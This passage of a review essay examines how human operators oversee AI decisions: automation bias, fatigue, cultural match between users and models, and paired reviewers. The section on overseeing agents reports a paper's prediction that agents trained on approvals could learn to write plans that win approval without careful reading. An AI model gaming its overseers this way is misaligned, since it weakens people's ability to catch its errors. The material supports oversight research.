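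The second study, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), compared a fast, less accurate AI with a slow, more accurate one. When the fast AI was wrong, simulated teams of eight were right 74.1% of the time without EEG and 81.8% with it. When the slow AI was wrong, teams of four improved from 85.9% to 92.8% with EEG, but teams of eight were already right every time without it. The researchers attribute the difference between the two AIs to speed, because a delay gives people time to form their own view. But the AIs also differed in accuracy, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

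Both papers report millions of simulated decisions, all derived from 17 people, so the results look more precise than they are. The papers describe these participants identically, so the second study may not be independent of the first. No team used the system live. Live use would require each member to wear an EEG cap, and the model would need training on cases with known answers.

These studies address misplaced confidence rather than fatigue. They compare ways of combining people's answers but don't compare performance early and late in a watch. In the 2025 study, everyone did the blocks in the same order so that any tiredness would affect all the methods equally. An operator can trust a wrong answer while fully alert, or miss an error through drowsiness without having any confidence in the AI.

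### Proposals for overseeing AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, recommends many of these remedies for people who supervise AI agents but reports no experiments of its own. Like Bainbridge, it argues that people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to check it. This is plausible, but much of the evidence it cites comes from people who used AI for their own work, such as writing essays, rather than people who spent their time checking an agent.

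The paper proposes hiding known errors in an agent's output and giving operators who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. Airports already retrain staff who miss threats, but that doesn't show that the method works for agents, whose errors can be spread over dozens of steps. The paper also proposes enforced breaks, although mammogram readers did well when they chose their own. Approving an agent's requests may be more monotonous than reading mammograms, so that finding might not apply to operators.

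Another proposal is to let the agent finish a unit of work and then show the operator all its changes together. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. If the operator reviews commands in batches of 50, about 4.9% of the batches contain a dangerous one, which is roughly the prevalence the 45 planted errors produced. The operator also has far fewer requests to answer. But she has to find one dangerous command among 50, and batching doesn't work for actions she can't undo, such as sending an email.

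The paper also warns of a feedback loop. Developers may train agents on users' approvals, and tired operators tend to approve fluent, easily skimmed plans. The agent could then learn to write plans that win approval without careful reading. The paper recommends checking approvals against an independent measure of how well people are overseeing the agent. Planted errors could provide that measure, and developers could leave out approvals from sessions in which the operator missed the errors. The paper predicts this loop but doesn't demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

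The paper proposes monitoring operators by tracking, among other measures, how long they spend on each review and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. It acknowledges that this is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being useful once people have a reason to improve their score. A well-made planted error is harder to game than reading time, because the operator has to find it.

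## Cultural alignment between people and AI systems

A rested, attentive operator can still accept an AI's wrong answer because the answer rests on an assumption she shares. Suppose a bank's AI gives lower scores to applicants who have never had a loan. A loan officer from a place where nearly everyone borrows may think this sensible, while a colleague from a place where careful families avoid debt may question it. But the colleague may also reject good advice because the AI's reasoning seems strange to her.

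Discussions of culture and AI often treat three things as one, though each needs a different remedy. The first, value match, is cultural alignment in the strict sense, meaning how well an AI's values and manner fit those of its users. The second, user differences, is how trust in and use of the same AI vary between people with different cultural values. The third, organisational habits, is the set of rules, training and customs that shape how staff treat a machine's advice.

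Retraining the bank's AI to ignore past loans may improve the value match for one officer and worsen it for the other. If officers in Mumbai follow the AI more often than officers in Munich, that is a user difference. Requiring a written reason for every override changes an organisational habit without changing the AI or anyone's values.

### How researchers measure culture

Researchers often measure cultural differences between users with the scales that the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede developed to compare countries. Power distance is how readily people accept unequal power, and uncertainty avoidance is how uncomfortable they are with the unknown. Collectivism means putting the group before the individual, and long-term orientation means valuing persistence and planning. Masculinity, a dated term, means valuing competition and achievement over care.

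To measure value match, researchers can give a model a questionnaire written for people. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), they put Hofstede's survey to six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, in English and in Chinese. They collected 20 sets of answers for each combination of model, language and instructions, and they set the models to vary their answers so that each group of 20 resembled a small population. They then compared a model with a country by adding up the gaps on all of Hofstede's dimensions:

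distance = Σ |model's score − country's score|

Other researchers use the Integrated Values Surveys, which ask people around the world about subjects such as religion, authority and trust. The answers place each country on a map with two axes. One runs from survival values, such as economic security, to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. Tao and colleagues (2024) asked five GPT models the same questions and added them to this map. EurekAlert!'s *ChatGPT cultural values map* shows them among 107 countries and territories. *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ*, in the Russian magazine Профиль, reports that The Economist compared 25 popular models and found none that reflected the outlook of most African and Muslim countries.

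A model's position on such a map depends on the language of the question. MIT Sloan describes research that gave the same tests in Chinese and English to ChatGPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. One subject was how people explain a colleague's mistake. An analytic thinker might blame the colleague, while a holistic thinker might consider the workload or unclear instructions. National Law Review's *Generative AI's Hidden Cultural Tendencies* reports that the models' answers were more holistic in Chinese. Two managers who ask the same AI about the same employee in different languages could therefore get different advice.

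The main objection to these measures is that they describe countries, whereas an operator is one person. Suppose people in country A score half a standard deviation higher on power distance, on average, than people in country B, and that scores in both countries follow bell curves of the same width. If we pick one person from each country at random, the chance that the person from B has the higher score is:

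Φ(−0.5 ÷ √2) ≈ 0.36

An employer who used nationality to guess which of two people more readily accepts unequal power would be wrong more than a third of the time.

A model can also match a country's average without matching anyone who lives there. If half of the people score 20 on a cultural dimension and the other half score 80, a model that scores 50 matches the average exactly but is 30 points away from every person.

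A model does not necessarily reflect the values of the country that produced it. Профиль quotes a Russian researcher, Didenko, who argues that American models can pick up Indian values because companies pay workers in India to choose between the models' answers during training. He says Russian models reflect the values of staff at Russian technology firms, who are more willing than the average Russian to argue with a boss.

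### Does the same AI help some people more than others?

One answer to the objection about averages is to measure each person's values directly. Schwanz, Lui and colleagues did this at the US Air Force Research Laboratory for *The Impact of Cultural Values on Human-AI Collaboration in a Decision-Making Task* (2025).

Earlier work linked Hofstede's dimensions mostly to attitudes. Chien and colleagues (2016) found that people were more likely to rely on AI if they were less comfortable with uncertainty or less collectivist. In a 2023 study by Viberg and colleagues, teachers with a stronger long-term orientation trusted AI more, while those who scored higher on masculinity had more concerns about using it. Chi and colleagues (2023) linked higher power distance to higher expectations of AI and less tolerance for unreliable AI. Such attitudes may predict who will adopt an AI, but someone who trusts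 it more may accept more of its errors as well as more of its right answers.

Schwanz and colleagues therefore measured performance. Their 103 participants came from a university in the American Midwest, and 81% were South Asian. In each of 1,155 trials, participants looked at a cluster of small squares and diamonds for three seconds and decided which shape was more common. In some trials a large square or diamond surrounded the cluster, and they had to ignore it. They worked without help in one part of the session, with an AI that was right 80% of the time in another, and with one that was right 60% of the time in a third. A circle on a scale showed the AI's answer and its confidence.

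Participants were right 93% of the time in all three conditions. They took 1.53 seconds on average with the better AI and 1.56 seconds without help. The task left little room for an AI to help, because participants were much better at it than either AI. Someone who always followed the better AI would have been right 80% of the time.

Some values predicted accuracy when participants had no AI. Those with a stronger long-term orientation were less accurate, by three or four percentage points for each point on the scale. More collectivist participants were also less accurate, by one or two points, but only when a large shape surrounded the cluster. Neither link was significant when participants had an AI, and Schwanz and colleagues conclude that the AI helped participants with these values. But the AI was right only 60% of the time, while people were right more than 90% of the time, so it is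 hard to see how it could have helped unless its presence made them concentrate.

Power distance had no significant link to accuracy. With the more accurate AI, people answered about 0.08 seconds faster for each additional point they scored on power distance, and Schwanz and colleagues suggest they may have treated the AI as an authority. But they were just as fast without an AI, so they may simply answer quickly in general. With the less accurate AI, the link to speed was not significant. Uncertainty avoidance predicted slower answers without an AI, and masculinity predicted neither accuracy nor speed.

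These links may not all be real, because the researchers compared five values with four outcomes (accuracy, speed and two measures of eye movement), and about one of those 20 combinations should look significant by chance. They also couldn't compare cultural groups, because too few participants came from outside South Asia. And they didn't report how often each person followed the AI, which we would need to know to predict who will miss its errors.

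### Working with an AI from one's own culture

Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, studied value match. They compared ChatGPT, developed in the United States, with its Chinese counterpart, ErnieBot. They gave two versions of each model multiple-choice questions from established tests of norms, values and ways of thinking. The models' answers largely reflected the culture their training data came from.

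Tan and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people did creative work with an AI. When the AI's cultural background matched the user's, people produced more useful solutions but not more novel ones, and the benefit appeared only in tasks about local matters. A matched AI might therefore help someone plan a neighbourhood festival but not design a product for the world market. Tan and colleagues attribute the benefit to flow, a state of absorption in a task. They found the same pattern in a field study that used reports from employees and their supervisors.

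The benefit may come more from the model's knowledge than from its values. A model trained on more Chinese text probably knows more about Chinese festivals, which would help with local tasks but not with global ones. If users worked better because they were comfortable with the AI's values and manner, we would expect some benefit in global tasks too.

Ratings of usefulness can also depend on the rater's culture. In *The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor*, Chinese and Western assessors each found stories more appropriate when the writer came from their own culture. If the judges in Tan and colleagues' experiment shared the users' culture, they may have rated some solutions as more useful because those solutions seemed familiar. Creative tasks also have no single right answer, so the results don't show whether a matched user catches more of an AI's mistakes.

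A user and an AI can also become culturally aligned because the user changes. *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (刘, 2026), an article from a Chinese science newspaper, describes a study in which Indians and Americans wrote with an AI that completed their sentences. The Indians' wording began to sound more American. In another experiment, researchers secretly instructed an AI to favour or oppose social media, and its suggestions influenced what people wrote and, weeks later, what they thought of social media. An operator who finds an AI's assumptions natural after using it for a year may have learned them from the AI.

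### Overriding an AI whose bias differs

Alignment between an AI and its user could matter more when they judge other people. *It's only fair when I think it's fair* (Zipperling, Deck and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people override an AI less when its gender bias resembles their own.

Two experiments in the United States had 140 participants each. In one, participants decided which of ten applicants were eligible for credit. In the other, they judged which of ten offenders would commit another crime within two years. In both, participants made a first decision about each person, saw an AI's recommendation and then decided again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either an AI with no gender bias or a biased one. In the credit task, the unbiased AI approved 40% of men and 40% of women, while the biased AI approved 60% of men and 20% of women. Both AIs assessed 80% of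 applicants correctly.

The researchers measured the match between a participant's first decisions and the AI's recommendations in two ways:

acceptance-rate match = 1 − ½ × (difference for men + difference for women)

gender-gap match = 1 − ½ × |AI's gender gap − participant's gender gap|

The difference for men is between the share of men the AI approves and the share the participant approves, and likewise for women. The gender gap is the share of men approved minus the share of women approved.

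In both experiments, participants overrode the AI less when their acceptance rates were closer to the AI's. But a closer match in the gender gap made no significant difference to overrides in either experiment. The paper therefore overstates the support for its conclusion that people override an AI when its gender bias differs from theirs.

The first result may be partly arithmetic. Suppose the AI approves three of five men and one of five women, and a participant initially approves all five men and three of the five women. Both have a gender gap of 40 percentage points. But she has approved four more people than the AI, so if she keeps to her decisions, she has to override it at least four times. Someone who initially approves three men and one woman may not have to override it at all. The more generous participant overrides the AI more often, even if neither participant has thought about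 gender.

The researchers counted an override whenever the final decision differed from the AI's recommendation. Counting only the cases where the first decision also differed would be a better test, because it would show who gave way to the AI.

Participants also rated the AI as fairer when its acceptance rates were closer to their own. Those who thought it fairer overrode it less in the crime task, but not significantly less in the credit task. Zipperling and colleagues deliberately left accuracy out of their analysis, so we can't tell from their results whether the extra overrides corrected errors or introduced them.

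Other cited studies also suggest that people prefer an AI that shares their outlook. In work on organ donation by Narayanan and colleagues (2023), people relied more on an AI whose values they saw as similar to their own. Wang and colleagues (2023) found that students preferred a gender-biased career recommendation system to one without that bias.

### Assistants with political opinions

People may benefit from working with an AI they disagree with. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* reports randomised trials from 2025 in which 2,500 people evaluated information with help from either a neutral or a politically partisan version of GPT-4o. Compared with the neutral version, the partisan versions improved people's performance, made them more engaged and reduced bias in their evaluations. These benefits were larger when the assistant's views opposed the participant's.

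But people trusted the partisan assistants less. They underestimated how much the partisan assistants helped them and overestimated how much the neutral one did. A company that chose an assistant by asking its staff which one they found most helpful might choose the one that helped them least.

The researchers suggest that a neutral assistant may let people stop thinking, while a partisan one prompts them to engage. Another possible reason is that approval from an opponent is better evidence than approval from an ally. Suppose a claim flatters the political left. A left-leaning assistant endorses 90% of such claims that are true and 50% of those that are false, while a right-leaning assistant endorses 60% and 10%. Someone who is 50% sure of the claim should become 64% sure if the left-leaning assistant endorses it and 86% sure if the right-leaning one does. She can make this adjustment only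 if she knows which way each assistant leans.

The researchers also gave some people two assistants, one biased to each side of the participant's views. This closed the gap between how much the assistants helped and how much people thought they helped. In the example above, if the assistants err independently, someone who hears both endorse the claim should be about 92% sure of it. When the assistants disagree, that person has a reason to look at the evidence directly.

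The result on politically opposed assistants is the most promising one on value match, because the trials were large and measured how well people judged. But political leaning is only one part of culture, and political claims may provoke argument more readily than most. A radiologist probably has no political views about a CT scan, so it isn't clear what two opposed assistants would disagree about.

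### How two armed services used similar machines

An organisation can influence how people treat a machine, whatever their own values. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. The two have very similar automation. Each can track an aircraft or missile, identify it as friendly or hostile and fire without human input, or leave some of these steps to the crew.

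The Army favoured automation, and its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, warning that crews would have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. Critics later said that the training consisted of rote drills and gave crews too little practice in judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War may also have encouraged crews to trust it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it mistook coalition aircraft for enemy targets, and three people died. In some of the incidents the system wasn't in automatic mode, and an operator confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. Requiring a person to approve each attack therefore didn't prevent the error.

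The Navy favoured the crew over automation. Several trained sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. But in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one.

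In signal detection terms, the Patriot operators' mistakes were misses and the Vincennes crew's was a false alarm. We would expect this pattern if the Army had taught its crews a stricter criterion for overriding the machine than the Navy had.

However, four incidents aren't enough to show that organisational habits made the difference. Kahn and colleagues don't compare how often crews of each system identified aircraft correctly, and the circumstances differed. A 2005 review attributed the Patriot incidents to the displays and software as well as to how the Army operated the system. The Vincennes crew were under extreme stress, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

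Some of the evidence of the Navy's scepticism also dates from after the disaster. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might malfunction, but this can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned three years earlier. The manual also told crews who were short of time to assume that an aircraft was hostile if they couldn't get the correct reply from it, so distrusting the equipment didn't necessarily make them slower to fire.

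Civilian organisations can have similar habits. Kahn and colleagues cite the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. The system wasn't AI, but the people who relied on its figures found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the software was wrong. Warning one investigator about automation bias might have done little if her employer treated the system as infallible.

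### The arguments for and against a closer match

The argument for making an AI match its users has three premises:

1. People misunderstand or distrust an AI whose values and assumptions differ from theirs.
2. As a result, they reject or ignore some of its right answers.
3. A closer match would prevent this without making them accept more of its wrong answers.

It follows that a closer match would improve decisions.

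The part of the first premise about distrust has some support, since Zipperling and colleagues' participants thought an AI fairer when its decisions resembled their own. The part about misunderstanding is plausible but has less evidence. *Cultura Ignota* raises the possibility that miscommunication could have severe consequences, for example in medicine or military intelligence, if a model performs a different culture from the one its user expects.

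The second premise is weaker. Lower trust didn't stop people from benefiting from the partisan assistants, and Zipperling and colleagues didn't separate rejections of right answers from rejections of wrong ones. None of these studies tested the third premise. Tan and colleagues found that matched users did more useful creative work but didn't measure whether those users accepted more mistakes.

The opposing argument also has three premises:

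1. Operators often discover an AI's error because they disagree with its answer.
2. The more closely an AI's assumptions match an operator's, the less often she disagrees with it when it is wrong.
3. She is unlikely to find the errors she agrees with in some other way.

It follows that a closer match lets more errors through.

The first premise is reasonable, since few people recheck an answer that already seems right. The partisan trials lend some support to the second, because people gained most from assistants with opposing views. Zipperling and colleagues' results are also consistent with it, though fewer overrides don't necessarily mean fewer corrected errors. The third premise depends on the workplace. A bank that rechecks a random sample of its loans, or a hospital that follows up its patients, can find errors that both the AI and the staff missed.

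Both arguments can be partly right. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 loan recommendations and 200 of them are wrong. The table compares a loan officer whose values match the AI's with two officers whose values don't. Each decision is yes or no, so overriding a recommendation reverses it.

| Officer | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
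| Close match | 40 | 40 | 800 |
| Poor match, distrusts the AI's reasoning | 60 | 120 | 740 |
| Poor match, notices its mistaken assumptions | 120 | 60 | 860 |

The two officers with a poor match each override the AI 180 times and catch more errors than the officer with a close match, but one makes worse decisions than the AI alone and the other makes better ones. Researchers who counted only overrides couldn't distinguish the two, nor could an employer who asked how much each officer trusted the AI.

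The kind of similarity between the AI and the operator may also matter. An AI that writes dates in the local order and uses words staff understand prevents mistakes without making staff share its view of who deserves a loan. Shared judgement is riskier because the operator is there to check the AI's judgement. Employers could therefore match an AI's language and manner to their staff while choosing some reviewers who are likely to question its assumptions. This is only a proposal, since none of these experiments varied manner and judgement separately.

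### Cultural prompting and training

The simplest way to change how well an AI's values match a person's is cultural prompting, or telling the model to answer as someone from a particular country would. Tao and colleagues tested this in 2024 with GPT models that OpenAI has since replaced.

*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the approach with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It used ten questions from the Integrated Values Surveys. Without a cultural prompt, the models' answers leaned systematically towards some cultures. Naming a country in the prompt brought their answers closer to that country's average in many cases, but not all. The researchers also used DSPy, software that automatically searches for prompts that score well on a chosen measure. The prompts it found brought the answers closer in several tests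 on cases the search hadn't used.

*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tested eight models on six countries, again by adding up distances on cultural dimensions. Cultural prompting reduced the total distance for seven of the eight models, but the results varied by country. For the United States, the total across all models fell from 1,028 to 892, or 13%. For Iran, it rose by 40 points, or 3.5%. The models also did worse than expected when they answered as French people. The United States had the closest match both before and after prompting.

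The objection about national averages also applies to cultural prompting. A prompt that names Iran can at best bring a model closer to the average Iranian, who may have little in common with a doctor using the model in Tehran. The doctor could describe her own views instead, but a sycophantic model might then simply agree with her.

Developers can also train a model on cultural material. In *AlignCultura*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026) built a test of 1,500 English prompts covering 30 areas of culture, and judged whether models' answers were helpful, harmless and honest. Models with extra cultural training had 18% fewer cultural failures and scored 4% to 6% higher on the three qualities combined. Answering a question about a funeral custom respectfully is worthwhile, but it is a different skill from giving a loan officer advice whose errors she can spot.

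None of these tests of prompting or model training measured decisions that people made with the model, so they don't show that either method improves a team's decisions. The trials of partisan assistants did measure people's judgement, which improved when they were given a biased assistant, particularly one whose bias opposed their own.

Staff training is another option, but there is little evidence for it. Tan and colleagues recommend teaching people how AI models differ across cultures, and Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users and regular reviews of an organisation's policies. Neither group tested its proposal. Employers should check how training affects people's decisions before relying on it, because the Patriot crews' training may have taught them to trust the system too much.

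## How the three problems combine in one team

Many safety-critical workplaces have more than one person check for errors. For example, two radiologists may read the same mammogram, and two nurses may calculate the same drug dose. A second operator could help with all three problems, because she may have different expectations, be less tired or come from a different background. But she may catch few of the errors the first operator missed if both trained at the same bank and are at the end of the same shift.

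### What a second operator adds

Suppose an AI assesses 1,000 loan applications and gets 50 wrong. Two loan officers check every assessment, and each misses 30% of the errors, or 15. An error gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens to 9% of the errors (30% × 30%), or 4.5 on average.

Now suppose both officers believe that people who have never borrowed are bad risks. When the AI wrongly rejects such an applicant, its answer fits what both already believe, so both tend to accept it. If p is each officer's chance of missing an error and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between their misses, then:

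P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The correlation is 0 if the officers' misses are independent and 1 if they always miss the same errors. The table uses a correlation of 0.5 and an assumed miss rate of 45% for each officer late in the shift.

| Errors missed, out of 50 | One officer alone | Both officers, independent | Both officers, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the shift (p = 0.30) | 15 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
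| Late in the shift (p = 0.45) | 22.5 | 10.1 | 16.3 |

The second officer adds less than expected because she can help only with errors the first one missed. Her chance of missing one of those is the formula divided by p, which is p + ρ(1 − p). Early in the shift this is 65%, so she catches only 35% of the errors her colleague missed, even though she catches 70% of all errors.

Late in the shift, the two like-minded officers let through about 16 errors, more than a fresh officer working alone would. Rest would reduce this to about 10, and so would making their misses independent. Doing both would reduce it to 4.5.

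Adding a second officer also increases false alarms. If each officer wrongly flags 10% of the 950 correct assessments, one officer flags 95 and two independent officers flag about 180. Someone then has to settle the disagreements. In English breast screening, a third reader or a group usually settles them, according to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol for the trial of reading order.

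The correlation and the late miss rate are assumptions, and operators don't always get worse during a shift. Before their own study of mammogram readers, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four studies that had tested for a vigilance decrement in real work. One of the two radar studies found a decrement after 30 to 45 minutes, and the other, with 16 operators, found none.

### Why two people miss the same errors

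People with nothing in common may still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to spot. Suppose half of the AI's errors are easy and each officer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 50%. Each officer still misses 30% overall, but both miss the same 6.5 errors out of 50 on average, instead of the 4.5 expected if their misses were independent. Their misses then have a correlation of about 0.19 without any shared belief. To find out whether a shared background adds to this, an employer would have to compare similar and mixed pairs on the same errors.

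Two operators may also tire at the same point, so the English trial reversed the case order for some second readers. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, had found that readers at one centre called back more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

But reversing the order would help little even if operators did get worse during a session. Suppose each loan officer misses 30% of the errors in the first half of a session and 45% in the second, and their misses are otherwise independent. Both would miss about 7.3 of the 50 errors if they worked in the same order, and about 6.8 if one worked in reverse order. Together they would catch just over 1% more errors, an improvement that even a trial with 1.2 million women might not detect.

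*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested how much a second inspector adds. Participants searched 320 images resembling mammograms for a rare letter E, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair. In the first experiment, second inspectors didn't see the first inspector's marks. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71% between them. Cymek calculated that two independent solo inspectors would have found 65%.

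The people in pairs also did better individually, finding 50% and 46%. At those rates, independent pairs would find about 73%, slightly more than these pairs did, so their misses were close to independent. But the pairs were strangers who never communicated, and nobody has strong beliefs about the letter they were looking for. Two officers who learned the same lending rules have more reason to make the same mistakes.

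In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. Cymek had scripted these marks, which were correct for the first three quarters of the images and then stopped. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, and first inspectors spent 8.9. After the marks stopped, second inspectors found 34% of the targets, compared with 44% for first inspectors, though this difference could be due to chance. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

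Pairs who monitor a machine at the same time may gain less. Cymek cites two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals. In two studies with a simulated chemical plant, people checked automated decisions less often when they had a partner, and in one of these the pair together checked no more than one person alone. In the loan example, with a correlation of 0.5, adding a second officer brings no benefit if it raises each officer's miss rate from 30% to 42%.

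### Noticing a problem without correcting it

Operators who notice an error may still base decisions on it. *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management* (Paulus, Fathi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment, without AI, that used a fictional epidemic modelled on the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Of the 24 participants, 21 had experience in crisis work. Analysts in three groups had two and a half hours to work out which districts most needed help.

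The researchers had split the data on each country's worst-hit district so that each analyst's file showed only one month of that district's cases. One district had 310 cases over four months, but the first month's file showed only five. The analysts could get the true total only by merging their files.

All three groups noticed that their files differed, but none managed to merge them, and each ended up relying on one member's data. Efforts to correct the data peaked in the fourth half-hour and fell in the last, when the groups hurried to finish their maps and tables. In terms of the loan example, working from one file pushes the correlation towards 1, because everyone who uses it inherits its mistakes.

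Decision-makers then joined the groups and had an hour to place treatment centres. They questioned the data at first but soon pressed for a decision, and one said that "indecision kills". Afterwards, participants could request further datasets from a list of ten summaries, five supporting their choice of priority district and five opposing it. The 17 people in the analysis chose an average of 2.9 supporting datasets and 1.8 opposing ones (p = 0.011). Because the summaries revealed what each dataset showed, the supporting ones were unlikely to show that a participant's choice was wrong.

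This looks like confirmation bias, and it is worrying because the groups knew their data had been incomplete. It wasn't a vigilance decrement, since the analysts had spotted the problem and were busy throughout. The experiment can't show that time pressure caused the neglect, because all the groups faced the same deadlines. They might have spent the last half-hour on maps and tables even with more time.

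### When the AI directs the team's attention

An AI may also lead teammates to miss the same things by drawing their attention to the same place. In *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams*, Zvelebilova, Savage and Riedl (2024) had 20 teams (69 people) work on a 40-minute puzzle about treasure chests with a voice assistant that played recorded clues. They randomly assigned each team an assistant that was either helpful or misleading and sounded either human or robotic.

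Teams were 1.5 times as likely to discuss an item just after the assistant mentioned it as at other times, and this effect did not differ significantly between helpful and misleading assistants. Teams with a misleading assistant also adopted some of its vocabulary. One team had been calling the jewels "diamonds" but switched to "gems" after a false clue used that word. These teams adopted the assistant's words mainly for minor items, and less readily for the symbols that the false clues were about.

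The change of focus could do harm even if the words themselves do little. If an AI report mentions an applicant's income, two loan officers may both discuss the income and overlook a mistake about the applicant's debts. The experiment didn't test this, because it measured what teams talked about, not which errors they missed.

Zvelebilova and colleagues also asked participants how well their team understood its task and its ways of working. Teammates' answers agreed least when a misleading assistant sounded human and most when it sounded robotic. The researchers suggest that people found it easier to treat the robotic voice as an outsider and unite against it.

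If so, a familiar manner may sometimes leave people unsure whom to believe, rather than uniting them around a wrong answer the way a shared outlook does in the loan example. But the study had only five teams for each version of the assistant and no teams without an assistant. Teammates can also agree about how their team works and still be wrong about the puzzle.

### Does time pressure strengthen confirmation bias?

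Participants in Paulus and colleagues' study had little time and favoured their own earlier decision, whereas the hurried pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment moved further from their own estimates towards the AI's. Earlier research without AI is also mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which criminal investigators relied more on their existing beliefs under time pressure, and another in which a timer strengthened confirmation bias in legal judgements. But time pressure made no significant difference in a study of software testing.

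One possible explanation is that people in a hurry take whichever answer is easiest to get. The pathologists had the AI's figure on the screen, while the crisis teams had only their own data and the decision they had just made. If so, time pressure would strengthen automation bias when an AI answers first and confirmation bias when an operator has to rely on what she already thinks.

The pathologists also had a better reason to rely on the AI when the timer was running, because the software blurred the image after 7.5 of the 10 seconds, leaving them with less evidence of their own. Only Rosbach and colleagues compared people with and without time pressure, so their result is better evidence of its effect. Neither experiment shows the effect of tiredness, since someone can be tired with plenty of time or hurried at the start of a shift.

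### Remedies that compete with each other

Remedies for one problem can make another worse, often because they compete for the same time. If a check takes two minutes, an operator can check 30 outputs in an hour. If she also spends a minute on each output reading arguments for and against the AI's answer, she can check only 20. To check all 30, she would have to work for 90 minutes, which could tire her more.

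The table shows what two operators could do in an hour if there were more outputs than they could check. It assumes that 5% of outputs are wrong and that each operator normally catches 70% of the errors she checks for. The last row uses a catch rate of 90%, which is a generous estimate of how much the arguments would help.

| How two operators spend the hour | Outputs checked | Errors caught, on average |
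|---|---|---|
| Each checks different outputs | 60 | 2.1 |
| Both check the same outputs, independent misses | 30 | 1.4 |
| Both check the same outputs, ρ = 0.5 | 30 | 1.2 |
| Each checks different outputs and reads both arguments | 40 | 1.8 |

Even if the arguments helped the operators catch every error in the outputs they checked, the operators would find 2.0 errors in the hour, fewer than if they had skipped the arguments and checked more outputs. So when many outputs go unchecked, it may be better to save the arguments and the second operator for the most serious or doubtful cases. But if staff must check every output, as they would with drug doses, both could be worth the extra hours.

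Planted errors also take time. The 45 in the earlier example would add an hour and a half at two minutes each. They may also cause needless overrides. If every flag in that example reversed the AI's decision, the extra false alarms would raise the number of wrong decisions from about 5 to about 10, even though the operator caught more real errors. Planted errors are therefore safer when a flag leads to a second look.

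Showing the second operator what the first one flagged involves a similar trade-off. In Cymek's second experiment, second inspectors averaged 0.4 false alarms, compared with 3.8 for first inspectors, but they also spent less time searching. Having operators work separately makes them more independent but leaves more disagreements to resolve.

Choosing operators with different outlooks could reduce the overlap in their misses. In the loan example, lowering the correlation between the two officers' misses from 0.5 to 0.2 would cut the errors that get past both of them early in the shift from about 10 to 6.6. In *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on ship crews and remote operators, Josten (2026) notes that differing interpretations can disrupt coordination but may reduce bias when people discuss them openly. The two officers should probably record their answers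 before they talk, because otherwise one may adopt the other's view.

The combined effect of these remedies is uncertain. Recchia and colleagues tested arguments for both answers but not breaks or planted errors, while Buser and colleagues' airport experiment varied session length without trying to reduce confirmation bias. Their results can't show whether an operator who gets both kinds of remedy catches more errors or just becomes slower and more suspicious. Rosbach and colleagues suggest testing cognitive forcing functions under time pressure, which would at least show whether people still stop to think when hurried.
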